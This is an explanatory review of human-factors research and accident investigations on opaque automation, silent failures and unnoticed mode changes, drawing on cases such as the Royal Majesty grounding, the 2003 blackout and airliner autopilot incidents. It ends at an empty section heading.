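# How opaque or unexpected behaviour by autonomous systems affects human decisions: evidence from experiments and accident investigations

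## What opaque and unexpected behaviour means, and how its effects are studied

When an automated system is opaque or behaves unexpectedly, the people in charge of it can make bad decisions. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together, have examined both problems since computers spread through airliner cockpits in the 1980s. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation, but Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found the same patterns among pilots and among physicians using computer-based equipment in critical care.

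*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a person used to perform. The operator is the person who supervises, uses or can override such a system, such as a pilot, driver, clinician or computer user. A system is opaque if the operator cannot readily find out what state it is in, what it will do next or why it behaves as it does. An automation surprise occurs when the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. For example, an aircraft may dive unexpectedly or fly level past the point where its crew expected it to start descending.

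### Opacity and surprise

An everyday test of a system's opacity is whether its users have to ask three questions: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? The questions reflect the puzzlement of pilots studied by Earl Wiener of the University of Miami. His *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) describes three years of research among crews at two US airlines who flew the Boeing 757, then a new and highly automated aircraft. The pilots were enthusiastic on the whole, but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload and errors. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, lists a fourth question, how did I get here, and reports that pilots in modern cockpits still ask questions of this type.

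An automated system is not opaque, however complicated its software, if the operator can tell at a glance what it is doing and why. Under the FAA standard, automation should similarly keep the user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. A mode is a setting that determines how the system responds to the same input or situation. For example, an autopilot may hold a compass heading in one mode and follow a radio beam to the runway in another. Because a display of the system's present state does not necessarily show what it will do next, *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends cues that let users predict its future actions. Without such cues, people can only react, and in fast work they may have no time to recover.

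A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Barshi and colleagues use the term "apparent non-determinism" for behaviour that the designer can predict completely but the pilot cannot, because the same pilot action has different effects depending on which part of the automation is active. When software is trained by machine learning, even its developers may be unable to explain an output.

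Opacity is also distinct from autonomy. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a security service that uses an opaque object-recognition program to flag possible threats. The program may flag the wrong thing unpredictably, but a person decides what to do before anyone acts on it. If engineers build the same program into a weapon that selects and engages targets, that person loses the chance to catch the mistake.

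A system can be opaque without surprising anyone. For example, the digital controller of an aircraft engine keeps the engine within its operating limits, and pilots don't need to follow its adjustments. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) argues that pilots could not meaningfully improve safety by controlling the engine by hand. The paper accepts full automation of a task where little is at stake, or where the system is very reliable and works in a "closed" setting, meaning one with few and well-defined contacts with the outside world, such as a lift shaft but not a street with traffic.

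People can also be surprised when the relevant fact is on display. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, reprints a pilot's report of an approach to Atlanta on autopilot. The aircraft was following the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The captain turned a knob to preset a heading in case they had to abandon the landing, but unknowingly pushed it in far enough to make the autopilot hold its present heading instead. Neither pilot noticed the mode display change from "LOC TRK" to "HDG HLD". They had little reason to look, because the bank indicator stayed centred while the aircraft held its heading, and the map scale they had chosen was too coarse to show a small drift. The aircraft drifted right, towards the approach path of a parallel runway.

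### How an operator decides

An operator's decision about an automated system has five steps: expecting something of the system, noticing what it does, explaining any difference, choosing a response and carrying it out. The pilot who reported the Atlanta incident expected the autopilot to follow the beam down, but saw the indicator for the descent path move past the point where the descent should have begun, and found the explanation on the mode display. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and steered back, just as the controller called to warn of the drift.

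An operator's expectations come from a mental model, the set of beliefs about how the system works and what it will do next. Opacity gradually makes this model less accurate, because operators who cannot see the system's logic at work have few chances to correct wrong beliefs about it. Training does not always make up for this. Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a certain number of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job.

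Unexpected behaviour is hard to notice because people check least where they expect no change. Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom discovered a misunderstanding from the displays. They usually discovered it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, and by then they had less time to recover. The risk is greater when the system changes mode without a direct command from the operator, which is called an indirect mode change. If the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning, researchers call it an omission error. Woods and Sarter judged the potential for surprise greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak.

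Situation awareness, a standard term in the field, covers knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can notice odd behaviour without understanding it or being able to predict what follows, and opacity most directly harms that understanding. van Paassen and colleagues give the example of driving assistance that works from radar while the driver works from sight, so the car may respond to something the driver cannot identify. A surprise also forces the operator to search for an explanation when they are least able to take on the extra work of questioning a computer. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", by which greater trouble in the underlying process demands more monitoring and communication.

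How an operator responds depends largely on whether they believe the system. Appropriate reliance means accepting its output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias makes this harder. It is the tendency to let the output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, note that it can occur even when contradictory information is available. Acting on a system's wrong advice or indication is called a commission error. Opacity makes such errors harder to avoid because the operator cannot check the basis for the advice. Unexpected behaviour may instead lead the operator to distrust a system that is right.

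Action often involves a takeover, in which control passes from the system to the operator, whether planned or not. An operator who has done everything right up to this point can still fail. For example, van Paassen and colleagues observe that when a partly automated car brakes for an obstacle that does not exist, the driver has no quick way to override it. Software can also compress the steps. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that an AI coding agent reads a request, chooses an operation and runs it while the user sees a single turn in a chat window.

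Transparency is the degree to which a system shows the operator its state, intentions, reasons and uncertainty. The usual remedy for opaque behaviour is more transparency, but the approach to Atlanta is a reason for caution, because the crew had trouble noticing information they already had.

### What experiments and investigations can show

An experiment can isolate a cause by varying one thing between groups of participants or between trials and keeping the rest alike, so that the researcher can attribute differences in decisions to what varied. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* describes a 2021 study by Demir and colleagues in which three-member teams took reconnaissance photographs from a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some cases, the display of location information failed. In others, the third team member, a confederate of the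 experimenters posing as an autonomous system, misunderstood requests. The two participants worked around the broken display by passing each other the information they had. When the supposed autonomous system failed, they badgered it to carry out the request, and in many cases gave up and moved to the next target without a photograph. Some decided that the fault must be their own, reasoning that an artificial intelligence ought to know the task better than a beginner.

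A controlled comparison can also fail to support an impression from the field. After studying airlines that were introducing automated aircraft, Wiener and Curry had suggested that automation removes small errors and may make large blunders more likely. Wiener and others later used a specially designed simulator session to compare crews on two aircraft of the same family, the traditional DC-9 and the more automated MD-88. They found no statistically significant difference in the severity of errors, and two independent analyses agreed. The study did not provide the support Wiener had expected for his hypothesis, but it cannot rule out a modest effect, and whether more automation makes failures worse is still disputed.

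The weakness of experiments is that they differ from real work. Many use students, who have nothing at stake and perhaps an hour to learn the system. Researchers stage the faults, often at random and at a fixed rate, so participants can learn how often the system fails but not under what conditions. Experienced pilots and plant operators do learn those conditions. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex work. Studies of professional crews in full-mission simulators are closer to real conditions. Woods and Sarter describe the evidence as a funnel: simulators reveal many breakdowns between crew and automation, daily operations produce some, mostly harmless, and very few contribute to accidents.

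Accident investigators mostly study the few events that end in accidents. The stakes in these events were real, and investigators often have recordings of the instruments, the controls and the crew's voices, but they still have to infer what the operator was thinking. Barshi and colleagues could not confirm from the published cockpit transcript of one 737 MAX accident whether the captain had concluded that the aircraft was not about to stall. Investigators also have no control group, so they cannot tell from one crash how many other crews met the same behaviour and landed safely. They rarely study those crews, although Woods and Sarter credit operators' expertise with stopping most such sequences early. Voluntary incident reports, like the one from Atlanta, cover some of these events, but they are the pilots' own accounts, and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported.

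Investigators also know how the event ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was to the people involved. Woods and Sarter, drawing on *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), collect remarks that reviewers typically make, such as "How could they have missed X". In their view, when reviewers say that all the necessary data was available and ask why nobody put it together, the accident probably grew out of a minor event through a series of small misunderstandings, each of them recoverable.

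Many investigations end in a formal statement of cause. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, determines the "probable cause" of an accident, which is its members' judgement, from the evidence, of what most likely caused it. They often add a list of contributing factors. The purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to decide legal liability, and US law keeps the Board's report out of civil suits for damages. A finding that a crew failed to monitor airspeed concerns that flight, and is not a statistical estimate of how often other crews with the same displays would have failed too.

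The wording of such findings affects the statistics based on them. Woods and Sarter report that accident analyses list breakdowns in human performance as a contributor to about 70 or 75 per cent of aviation mishaps. But *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a habit, common to many industries, of blaming the people doing the work, at the "sharp end", and looking no further for causes. To the extent that accident analysts do this, the percentage reflects where they stopped looking.

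### The dispute over "automation failure"

Experimenters face a similar boundary problem when they decide what sort of failure to stage. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (*Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*), Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly, as a fault in the automated aid alone, or too broadly, as any human misconception about automation. They held that both definitions limit what models of human performance can explain. They reviewed three aviation events that the narrow definition does not fit and proposed a taxonomy with three main classes: elementary failures of single components, systemic failures in how equipment and logic interact, and breakdowns in the interaction between human and automation. They kept "human and organizational slips" in a separate category.

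They draw this distinction because an experimenter who switches off an automated function without warning is testing an elementary failure, and the result may not hold for a crew whose automation is working as designed on data from a bad sensor. The distinction matters less to operators. Van Paassen and colleagues write that operators regard any loss of automation support, or any erroneous behaviour by the automation, as an automation failure, whichever part caused it.

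Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, blames the interface between crew and machine. He argues that the main job of human factors is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, and that crews need this as much when the automation "performs as designed" and still leads to a safety event as when it breaks. The interface should show the current state and targets, anything that limits reaching those targets, when an operational boundary is near, whether the data are valid, whether the plan is operationally reasonable, and how to intervene. This gives designers something definite to build, but they must foresee what crews will need to be shown, and van Paassen and colleagues doubt that they always can. They cite a 737 MAX that lost a door plug in flight. A device opened the cockpit door when cabin pressure dropped, as intended,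 but the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

Cooke thinks even one operator paired with one automated system is too small a unit to study. Most automation works among several people and machines, failures cascade from one to another, and she sees little prospect of isolating a single point of failure. She would put the human slips back in the taxonomy, because a poor mental model may come from the product's design or from training that cannot keep up with software updates. She argues that researchers should try to predict how the whole system will respond. In a simulated space operation with mission control, astronauts, robots and orbiters, her colleagues introduced emergencies such as an asteroid strike and recorded who was talking to whom, where the vehicles were and how two participants' heart rates varied. Significant changes in the entropy of those signals, a measure of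 how disordered they are, marked the moments when the system reorganised.

Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, asks who decides what belongs to the system and whose expectations it has to meet. Hospital monitors, for example, can each work to specification and together produce so many alarms that staff stop responding. She also worries that, after an accident, the label "automation failure" directs attention to the technology and its testing, and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operator, while neither helps hold the organisation or its regulator to account. Chiou doubts that safety research needs an agreed classification, but she would keep an imperfect one, with overlapping labels, as a checklist for testing. An operator's unfamiliarity with a system could then count as both a training problem and an interface problem, which would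 bring together the people responsible for each.

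## Failures the system does not report

Engineers call a failure silent when it gives the operator nothing to notice. For example, a sensor drops out or a program stalls, but the screen looks the same as before and no alarm sounds. An operator can at least examine wrong advice. A silent failure leads to an omission error, in which the operator does not act because they take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

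Usually the system first works for a long time. The operator checks it, finds nothing wrong, and so checks less often and spends the time on other tasks. When the system then fails without a cue, nobody finds out until someone checks for another reason or the effects become obvious.

Researchers call this reduced checking "complacency". Gawron (2019) writes in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* that the US scheme for voluntary incident reports from pilots defines complacency as a kind of self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume without good reason that the system is in order. Under that definition, complacency is a fault in the operator, but checking less can also be a sensible use of time.

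### When checking less is rational

Suppose that a check costs c, mostly in attention taken from other work. The system has failed with probability p, and a failure that the operator misses causes a loss of L. If a check always reveals a failure in time to prevent the loss, its expected benefit is p times L, so checking pays when

pL > c.

Suppose the effort of a check, c, is 1 and the loss from a missed failure, L, is 5,000. If the system fails once in 1,000 uses, the expected benefit of a check is 5, well above c. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, the benefit is 0.5, which is less than c, so the operator does better to skip the check.

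But the operator has to estimate p from experience, and a record without failures is weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure. An operator with that record cannot tell whether the true failure rate is high enough to justify checking. Silent failures make the estimate worse, because those that do no harm never enter the record.

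The calculation also changes if the loss grows for as long as the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose the navigation system on a 40-hour voyage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any hour, and an unnoticed failure adds 200 to the loss every hour. An operator who thinks only about the past hour sees an expected benefit of 0.02 from a check that itself adds 1 to the loss. But after ten hours without a check, the chance that the system has failed is about 1 in 1,000. If nobody checks later, a failure will add another 6,000 over the remaining 30 hours, so the expected benefit of checking now is 6.

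The best interval between checks follows from the same quantities. Let the system fail at a rate of λ per hour, let the loss grow by g per hour, and let the operator check every T hours. An unseen failure then lasts T/2 hours on average, and the total cost per hour is c/T + λgT/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2c/λg),

which is ten hours in the example. Three checks at ten-hour intervals cost 3 and leave an expected loss of 4, compared with an expected loss of 16 for a voyage with no checks. If the system failed ten times as often, the best interval would be about three hours. A tenfold gain in reliability therefore justifies checking about a third as often, and on a long enough run it never justifies giving up checks altogether.

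This assumes that the check always reveals a failure. If it does so only with probability d, its expected benefit falls to dpL. If the check draws on the same faulty source as the display, d is zero and the check has no benefit, however often the operator repeats it.

### Experiments on complacency

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed high or stayed low for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

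After about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. Some of the constant routines were poor, which suggests that steady behaviour can reduce checking even when the system is not especially good. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. They could evidently see the failures but looked elsewhere when they had other work. That fits the model, in which little is lost by checking when there is nothing else to do.

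Reports from real flights also suggest that other tasks distract people from monitoring. Gawron describes a study by Jones and Endsley of 143 aviation incidents, in which failure to monitor was the most common error of situation awareness. The most common reason for that failure was distraction by another task. Personality may also affect monitoring. Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire on attitudes to automation, and those who scored high for complacency were worse at monitoring an automated system. However, they were also worse at a manual tracking task and reported more everyday lapses of attention, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattentiveness.

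Laboratory studies may underestimate how often operators miss failures that the system does not report. Experimenters usually stage several failures in a session, as Molloy and Parasuraman pointed out in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, once they know that the system can fail. An operator at work may meet only one such failure in years.

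Even when people notice a failure, they may respond poorly. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using stored rules. They varied how much of the decision the program took over, then made it fail. People who had left more of the work to the program had lower situation awareness, which was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason was that people had stopped actively working out the route themselves and were passively following the program's choices. If so, telling operators to watch the screen more closely would solve only part of the problem.

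### The "lumberjack" claim

If automation leaves people less involved in a task, more automation should make failures harder for them to handle. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of more than a dozen experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system recommends or carries out actions than when it only gathers or analyses information. The degree also rises as the person has less say in each of these stages.

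People using more highly automated systems performed better and had less work while the system functioned normally, but performed worse and had lower situation awareness when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Performance and awareness were most likely to suffer when the system selected actions as well as analysing information. Results varied considerably between experiments, most of which used people with little experience of the task.

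Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic simulator and did not find it (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). On their measure, situation awareness improved with more automation. However, the operators reported that with more automation they cooperated less well with the system and had more trouble staying in the loop.

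Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning's study had too little statistical power to detect a modest effect, had measurement problems and gave too little weight to what the operators said. Endsley also criticised the study in 2024. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a null result is still informative and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory.

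The measure of situation awareness was weak. Operators were asked after each scenario which readings had been important, but their answers do not show whether they knew the values of those readings as the failure developed. The operators may also have performed just as well despite their complaints, since experts who feel out of touch with a system may compensate by watching it more carefully. The lumberjack effect therefore has good support among novices in simple tasks, but its size among professionals is unknown.

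### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda with 1,509 people aboard for a voyage of about 41 hours to Boston. Less than an hour later its GPS receiver began to lose the satellite signal because the antenna cable had come apart at a connector. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading but does not correct for drift caused by wind and current.

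According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the receiver chirped for one second in all, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the officers' console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them during their watches. The receiver also had a switch for an external alarm, which the installer had not connected.

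The receiver marked its data as invalid, but nothing changed on the console because STN Atlas, the autopilot's manufacturer, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The company's designers expected a GPS receiver without a satellite position to send blank data or none at all. The map therefore continued to show the ship on its planned track while wind and sea carried it west-southwest at an average of about half a nautical mile an hour.

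The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which sounded if the GPS position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. But the autopilot made its estimate by dead reckoning from the same compass and speed readings as the GPS receiver, so the two positions agreed and the alarm did not sound. Earlier GPS faults had been brief, and had usually set off this alarm and made the radar map jump about, so the officers had learned to expect a clear warning of any GPS trouble. The NTSB applied Wiener and Curry's term "primary/backup inversion", which means relying on a backup warning instead of the main indication, in this case the letters on the receiver.

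The officers still plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the position from the GPS receiver, so the plots were bound to agree with the map. In the model's terms, they spent effort on a check whose d was zero. The ship also had Loran-C, which finds a position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems twice on the second afternoon and found them about a mile apart. The Board nevertheless concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking them, and that years of reliable GPS may have made a second source seem unnecessary.

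On the last evening, there were signs of trouble outside the ship. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He could not identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun. It was probably another buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. After the watch changed, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, but the second officer took no action. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The lookouts then reported blue and white water ahead.

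At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The failure had gone unnoticed for some 33 hours. A shallow-water alarm could have warned the officers perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the zero setting used in harbour.

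The Board found that the probable causes were the officers' overreliance on the automation, the cruise line's poor training, deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. Complacency explains the first day better than it explains the last two hours, when the second officer had evidence that the ship was off course and misled the master about the buoy.

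Some of the Board's recommendations did not depend on officers being more vigilant, including alarms that continue until someone silences them and bridge systems that compare independent position receivers. STN Atlas had warned in its own instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

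### The alarm failure before the 2003 blackout

Automated supervision can also fail without alerting anyone, as it did on 14 August 2003 in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company. Power grid operators cannot watch every line and voltage, so they rely on alarms to know where to look. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate measurements, but it could not warn the operators that the alarms had stopped.

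At 14:41 the main server running the alarm program failed. The system transferred the stalled program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the computer staff, who restarted the main server and by 15:08 believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them.

Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major transmission lines shut down after contact with overgrown trees. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms, but they did receive telephone calls about signs of trouble. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly shut down, and again at 15:19 to confirm the event. On the second call, a FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. Staff at a nuclear plant reported a voltage spike. At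 about 15:41 an operator was still suggesting that the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". A minute later, 88 minutes after the last alarm, a colleague told the computer staff that something was "seriously sick".

The operators took the absence of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong, which would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working. They could have checked this after AEP's first call, which described a specific event that should have triggered an alarm at FirstEnergy. They discussed the discrepancy among themselves but did not pursue it.

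The delay made the problem harder to fix. The Task Force's modelling indicated that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the later loss of another major line, Sammis-Star. By shortly before 16:06, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts. Once Sammis-Star shut down at 16:05:57, operators could no longer stop the cascade by cutting demand, and the blackout spread within minutes across an area with about 50 million people. In the simple model, losses grow steadily, but here the chance to prevent the worst of them ended when that line shut down.

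FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one employee told investigators that this was not unusual. The case therefore differs from the usual one, in which the system has worked reliably for a long time. The operators had reason to think a failure was possible, but nothing prompted them to suspect one that afternoon. The control room log does have an entry about the loss of alarms at 14:14, although the operator may have written it later.

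The North American Electric Reliability Council, the industry's standards body, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The Task Force's findings support much of this. FirstEnergy had no alarm for the failure of its alarm system and no wall map showing the state of the grid, and it had not used a simulator to train its operators for emergencies. Even with a prompt warning, the operators would have had to order a large cut in demand by hand, which they had never practised.

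## Mode changes the operator does not notice

When a broken cable cut off the satellite signal to the GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty, the receiver switched to dead reckoning and showed the letters "DR" on a small screen. This was an indirect mode change, because nobody on the bridge had asked for it. Indirect mode changes are also routine in equipment that is working as designed. They are dangerous because the operator's next action may have a different effect than it would have had a moment earlier.

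A "mode error" is an action that would suit a different mode from the one the system is in. People make mode errors even with modes they have chosen themselves. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 descended far too steeply towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The French investigators could not be certain why, but one likely explanation was that the crew entered "33" to ask for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute. An operator is in an even worse position after an indirect mode change, because they have no memory of selecting anything.

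### How indirect mode changes arise

Many indirect changes occur because the system has reached a target. For example, a pilot sets an altitude and a rate of climb. As the aircraft nears that altitude, the autopilot switches from its climb mode to a "capture" mode that eases the aircraft level, and then holds the altitude. Pilots want this to happen, and having to approve each step would be a nuisance, but the controls may work differently during the capture.

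*"Oops, It Didn't Arm"* (Palmer, 1995) describes a crew in an MD-88 simulator who were cleared to climb to 5,000 feet and had set that altitude on the autopilot. Shortly before they reached it, the autopilot changed to capture mode. The captain then turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. A few seconds earlier, this would have changed only the rate. In capture mode, turning the wheel also returned the autopilot to a plain climb and cancelled the instruction to level off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain noticed and levelled it at about 5,500.

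Other changes come from built-in limits, as when an autopilot ends a climb because continuing it would slow the aircraft too much. Some come from links between components: on many airliners, a pilot who changes the autopilot's vertical mode also changes how the autothrottle controls engine thrust. Software may also change mode because sensors indicate a new phase of the operation, such as touchdown.

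*Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (Leveson et al., 1997) lists indirect mode changes among the design features likely to confuse operators, along with side effects, inconsistent behaviour and limits on the operator's authority. In the MD-88 incident, an indirect mode change altered what the wheel did, and a side effect cancelled the level-off. The captain might have coped with either one alone.

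### Why a label is easy to miss

Airliners show a mode change as a few letters on the flight mode annunciator, a strip usually at the top of the pilot's main flight display. Pilots have to look straight at the letters to read them, and they have no reason to look at the moment an indirect change happens. On the Boeing 747-400, a green box appears around a new label for ten seconds to attract attention.

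Pilots can miss the green box that marks a mode change on a cockpit display. Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in *Why Pilots Miss the Green Box*, asked people to watch for green boxes at the edge of their vision while they worked on a demanding visual task. Participants missed more of the boxes when the surrounding display contained similar colours or moving elements. Cockpit displays contain many of both, so a signal that is easy to notice on a plain test screen may not be in flight.

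A pilot who reads the mode label must still remember what the mode does. On a Boeing 777, for example, "HOLD" means that the autothrottle has stopped moving the thrust levers and leaves them where they are, even if the speed is falling. A pilot could misread it as meaning that the autothrottle is holding the aircraft's speed.

*Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (Sarter and Woods, 1994) tested how well pilots keep track of modes. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 through a flight with events designed to test their knowledge of the flight management system, the computer that stores and flies the route. The pilots could operate the system in standard situations, but the events exposed gaps in their understanding of how it worked and in their awareness of its current mode. These gaps mattered most in abnormal situations with little time. An airline that judged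 its pilots only on ordinary flights might therefore miss them.

Sarter and Woods then studied 18 pilots in a full-mission simulator of the more highly automated Airbus A320 (*Team Play with a Powerful and Independent Agent*, 2000). Mode errors and surprises still occurred, but whereas errors on the older aircraft had more often come from something the pilot did, those on the A320 more often came from intervening late or not at all. Sarter and Woods suggested that this was because the A320's automation did more on its own and its functions were more closely linked. A failure to intervene is harder for a colleague to catch because there is no wrong action to see.

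These results did not show whether pilots had failed to look at the labels or had looked and not understood them. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) used eye tracking to investigate. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew a one-hour scenario in a full-mission simulator. The scenario included several events designed to challenge their grasp of the automation. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked and what they did, and tested their understanding of the modes.

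Both explanations were right. The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic changes. At other times they looked at the new label without working out what it meant for the aircraft. A brighter label might help pilots notice changes, but it would not help a pilot who read the label and misjudged what the aircraft would do next.

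The pilots' habit of watching speed and altitude also makes some sense. These show what the aircraft is doing in any mode, and a pilot who watches them closely will detect most unwanted changes in time. But a pilot can detect a wrong mode from them only after it has begun to affect the flight. In capture mode at 4,900 feet, the MD-88 looked much the same whether or not it was about to level off.

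### How common surprises are

In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) examined incident reports that pilots had voluntarily filed with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Such reports can reveal combinations of clearances, weather and settings that no experimenter would have thought to test. Neither these reports nor simulator studies can measure how often pilots are surprised at work, because experimenters choose the events in a simulator and the number of unreported surprises is unknown. A rise in reports may mean only that pilots have become more willing to file them.

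A survey can reach pilots who never file a report. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) uses a survey of airline pilots to compare two explanations of such surprise. One attributes it to complacency in the individual pilot. The other treats it as a normal part of making sense of a complicated situation, in which a pilot with a workable understanding of events meets something that does not fit and must revise that understanding with whatever help the crew and instruments provide.

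The answers fitted the second explanation well. If it is right, telling pilots to be more vigilant will prevent few surprises, and airlines would do better to help crews recover their understanding quickly. But the method may favour that result. Pilots can describe only the surprises they noticed, so their answers leave out harmless mode changes that nobody saw. Pilots may also be reluctant to describe themselves as complacent, or unable to tell that they were. The eye-tracking study, which did not depend on pilots' recollections, found that they had not looked at a good deal of information.

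### A formal check for disagreement

Designers can check for mode confusion before anyone flies the aircraft. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) proposed a way to test whether a display and a manual tell the user enough about a machine to do a given task. Their main case study was a pilot's use of the autopilot on a modern airliner.

The analyst first describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The analyst then describes the user's beliefs in the same form, showing which state the user thinks the machine is in and how each event the user can observe changes that belief. This second description comes from the manual, the training and the display.

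The analysis then tracks the machine's state, q, and the user's belief about that state, p, as a pair (q, p). An event the user can see may change both, but one the user cannot see changes only q. Starting from a pair in which the user is right, a computer follows every possible sequence of events and lists all the pairs that can result.

Not every difference between q and p matters. A driver need not know which gear an automatic gearbox has chosen in order to steer. So the analyst groups the states into classes according to what the user has to tell apart for the task. If c(q) is the class of the machine's actual state and c(p) the class of the state the user believes in, the design passes when

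c(q) = c(p)

for every pair that the system can reach. Degani and Heymann call a pair that breaks this rule an error state. They also look for two other faults. In a blocking state, the user can trigger a change that is missing from the user's model. In an augmenting state, the model includes a change that the machine will not in fact make.

The MD-88 incident shows why searching by computer is useful. The captain correctly understood what turning the wheel would do before the capture, but not during it. A test pilot would have found the problem only by turning the wheel in those few seconds, whereas an exhaustive search tries the action in every state. Rushby (2002), in *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises*, modelled the autopilot and a plausible version of the pilot's beliefs, and the program found the sequence after which those beliefs no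 longer matched the autopilot's behaviour.

Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu write in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* that formal verification can prove whether an "appropriately scaled" model of a system has a desired property. The proof applies only to the model, which has to be scaled because the number of states multiplies quickly. Ten components with five modes each have 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, combinations before the analyst adds any of the user's beliefs. A bigger difficulty is that the analyst must decide what the user notices, and the eye-tracking results suggest that users often fail to notice what the display shows.

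### The Watchkeeper that had not landed

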